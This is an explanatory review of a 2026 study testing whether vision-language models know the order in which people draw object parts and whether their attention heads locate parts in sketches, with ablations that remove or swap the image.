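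People tend to draw the body of a cup before its handle, though nothing about cups requires this. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) call such a habit a visual convention, a narrower idea than Goodman's claim that depiction itself is conventional. They tested whether nine multimodal language models have learned these conventions, using sketches of 25 kinds of object and a record of the order in which people drew the parts.

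Each model received a finished sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and had to put the parts in drawing order. The researchers used 100 sketches per category, all drawn in the category's most common order. One measure is the longest series of parts that appears in the same order in the person's drawing and the model's answer, as a share of all the parts. If a person drew the body, handle and opening of a cup, and the model answered body, opening, handle, the score would be two thirds.

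Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, averaging 0.89. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.84 and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.66. LLaVA's score is no better than random ordering, which would average two thirds for an object with three parts.

Models agreed with people more often where people agreed among themselves. Over 90% of people's drawings of aeroplanes, suitcases and coffee cups followed the most common order, compared with under 40% for angels, pigs and houses. Across the 25 categories, the correlation between human consensus and a model's agreement with people averaged 0.58 and was significant for eight of the nine models. Utintu and colleagues argue that a model that had memorised the dataset would do equally well on pigs and suitcases. But a general rule such as "start with the biggest part" could also produce this pattern without any knowledge of how people draw a particular object.

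The researchers then kept the text the same but replaced the sketch with a blank white canvas or a sketch of a different object, or removed it. Testing two models with these three changes on three measures gave 18 comparisons, and none showed a significant advantage for the real sketch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B put 79% of pairs of parts in the right order with the real sketch, 79% with the blank canvas and 83% with no image. The difference between the real sketch and no image was the only significant one, but one such result in 18 tests could easily be due to chance.

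Two further tests supported this. In one, the sketches had the usual parts drawn in an unusual order, and the model's answers did not reliably shift towards that order. In the other, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to choose which of two drawing orders belonged to a sketch, and it performed at chance with or without the image.

Utintu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge of drawing order lies in the language model. Almost all the evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because LLaVA-1.5-7B, the other model in the image tests, ordered parts at random. The conclusion may not apply to Claude Haiku 4.5. A finished drawing may also contain few clues to the order of its strokes, so a person might rely on habit too. The result shows that Qwen can answer questions about drawing order without the drawing, but not that it ignores drawings in general.

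### Finding parts by attention

The same study provides separate evidence that models do use the image to locate parts. A transformer has many attention heads, which control how much each piece of the input contributes to the next step. The researchers asked five open models questions such as "Where is the handle of the cup?" and picked the three heads whose attention was most concentrated and fell most strongly on the image.

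In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the point of strongest attention fell on the correct part in 46% of cases, compared with 56% for CLIPSeg, a model trained to mark out regions from text. LLaVA's attention rarely matched the part's outline closely, but it roughly overlapped the part more often than CLIPSeg's regions did. That advantage came partly from the method, which always marked a fifth of the image.

To check whether these heads matter, the researchers switched off the three they had selected most often and asked the model whether a part was on the left or right. Its preference for the correct side fell by 0.118, from 0.854, compared with a fall of 0.010 when they switched off three other heads in the same layers. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the heads help the model locate parts but are not essential.

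Parts became harder to locate as pictures lost detail. A pilot study compared photographs, grey versions and sketches at three levels of increasing sparseness. In the sparse sketches, attention fell on the correct part much less often but was only slightly more spread out. Concentrated attention is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has found the right place.

### Checking whether an answer depends on the drawing

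In Utintu and colleagues' study, none of the model's answers to questions about absent parts stated that the part was missing. One answer was "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing." Questions about absent parts can thus reveal when a model's answers follow whatever the question implies. CommonSketch includes many such questions, which revealed Molmo's tendency to answer yes.

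Questions about real parts need a different check, because a model that knows the drawing shows a zebra can guess that it has stripes. Asking the same questions without the image shows how often such guesses succeed. Showing a different object under the same name tests whether the model relies on the picture or the name. Unusual drawings, such as a zebra without stripes, are also useful because guessing from knowledge of zebras then gives the wrong answer.

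Naming an object from the full ImageNet list is less vulnerable to this problem, because the question doesn't reveal which object the drawing shows. Without the image, GPT-4o could only guess among 1,000 classes, so its 67.3% on ImageNet-Sketch must depend on the sketches. Removing the test image can't show how much of that ability came from training on other sketches.
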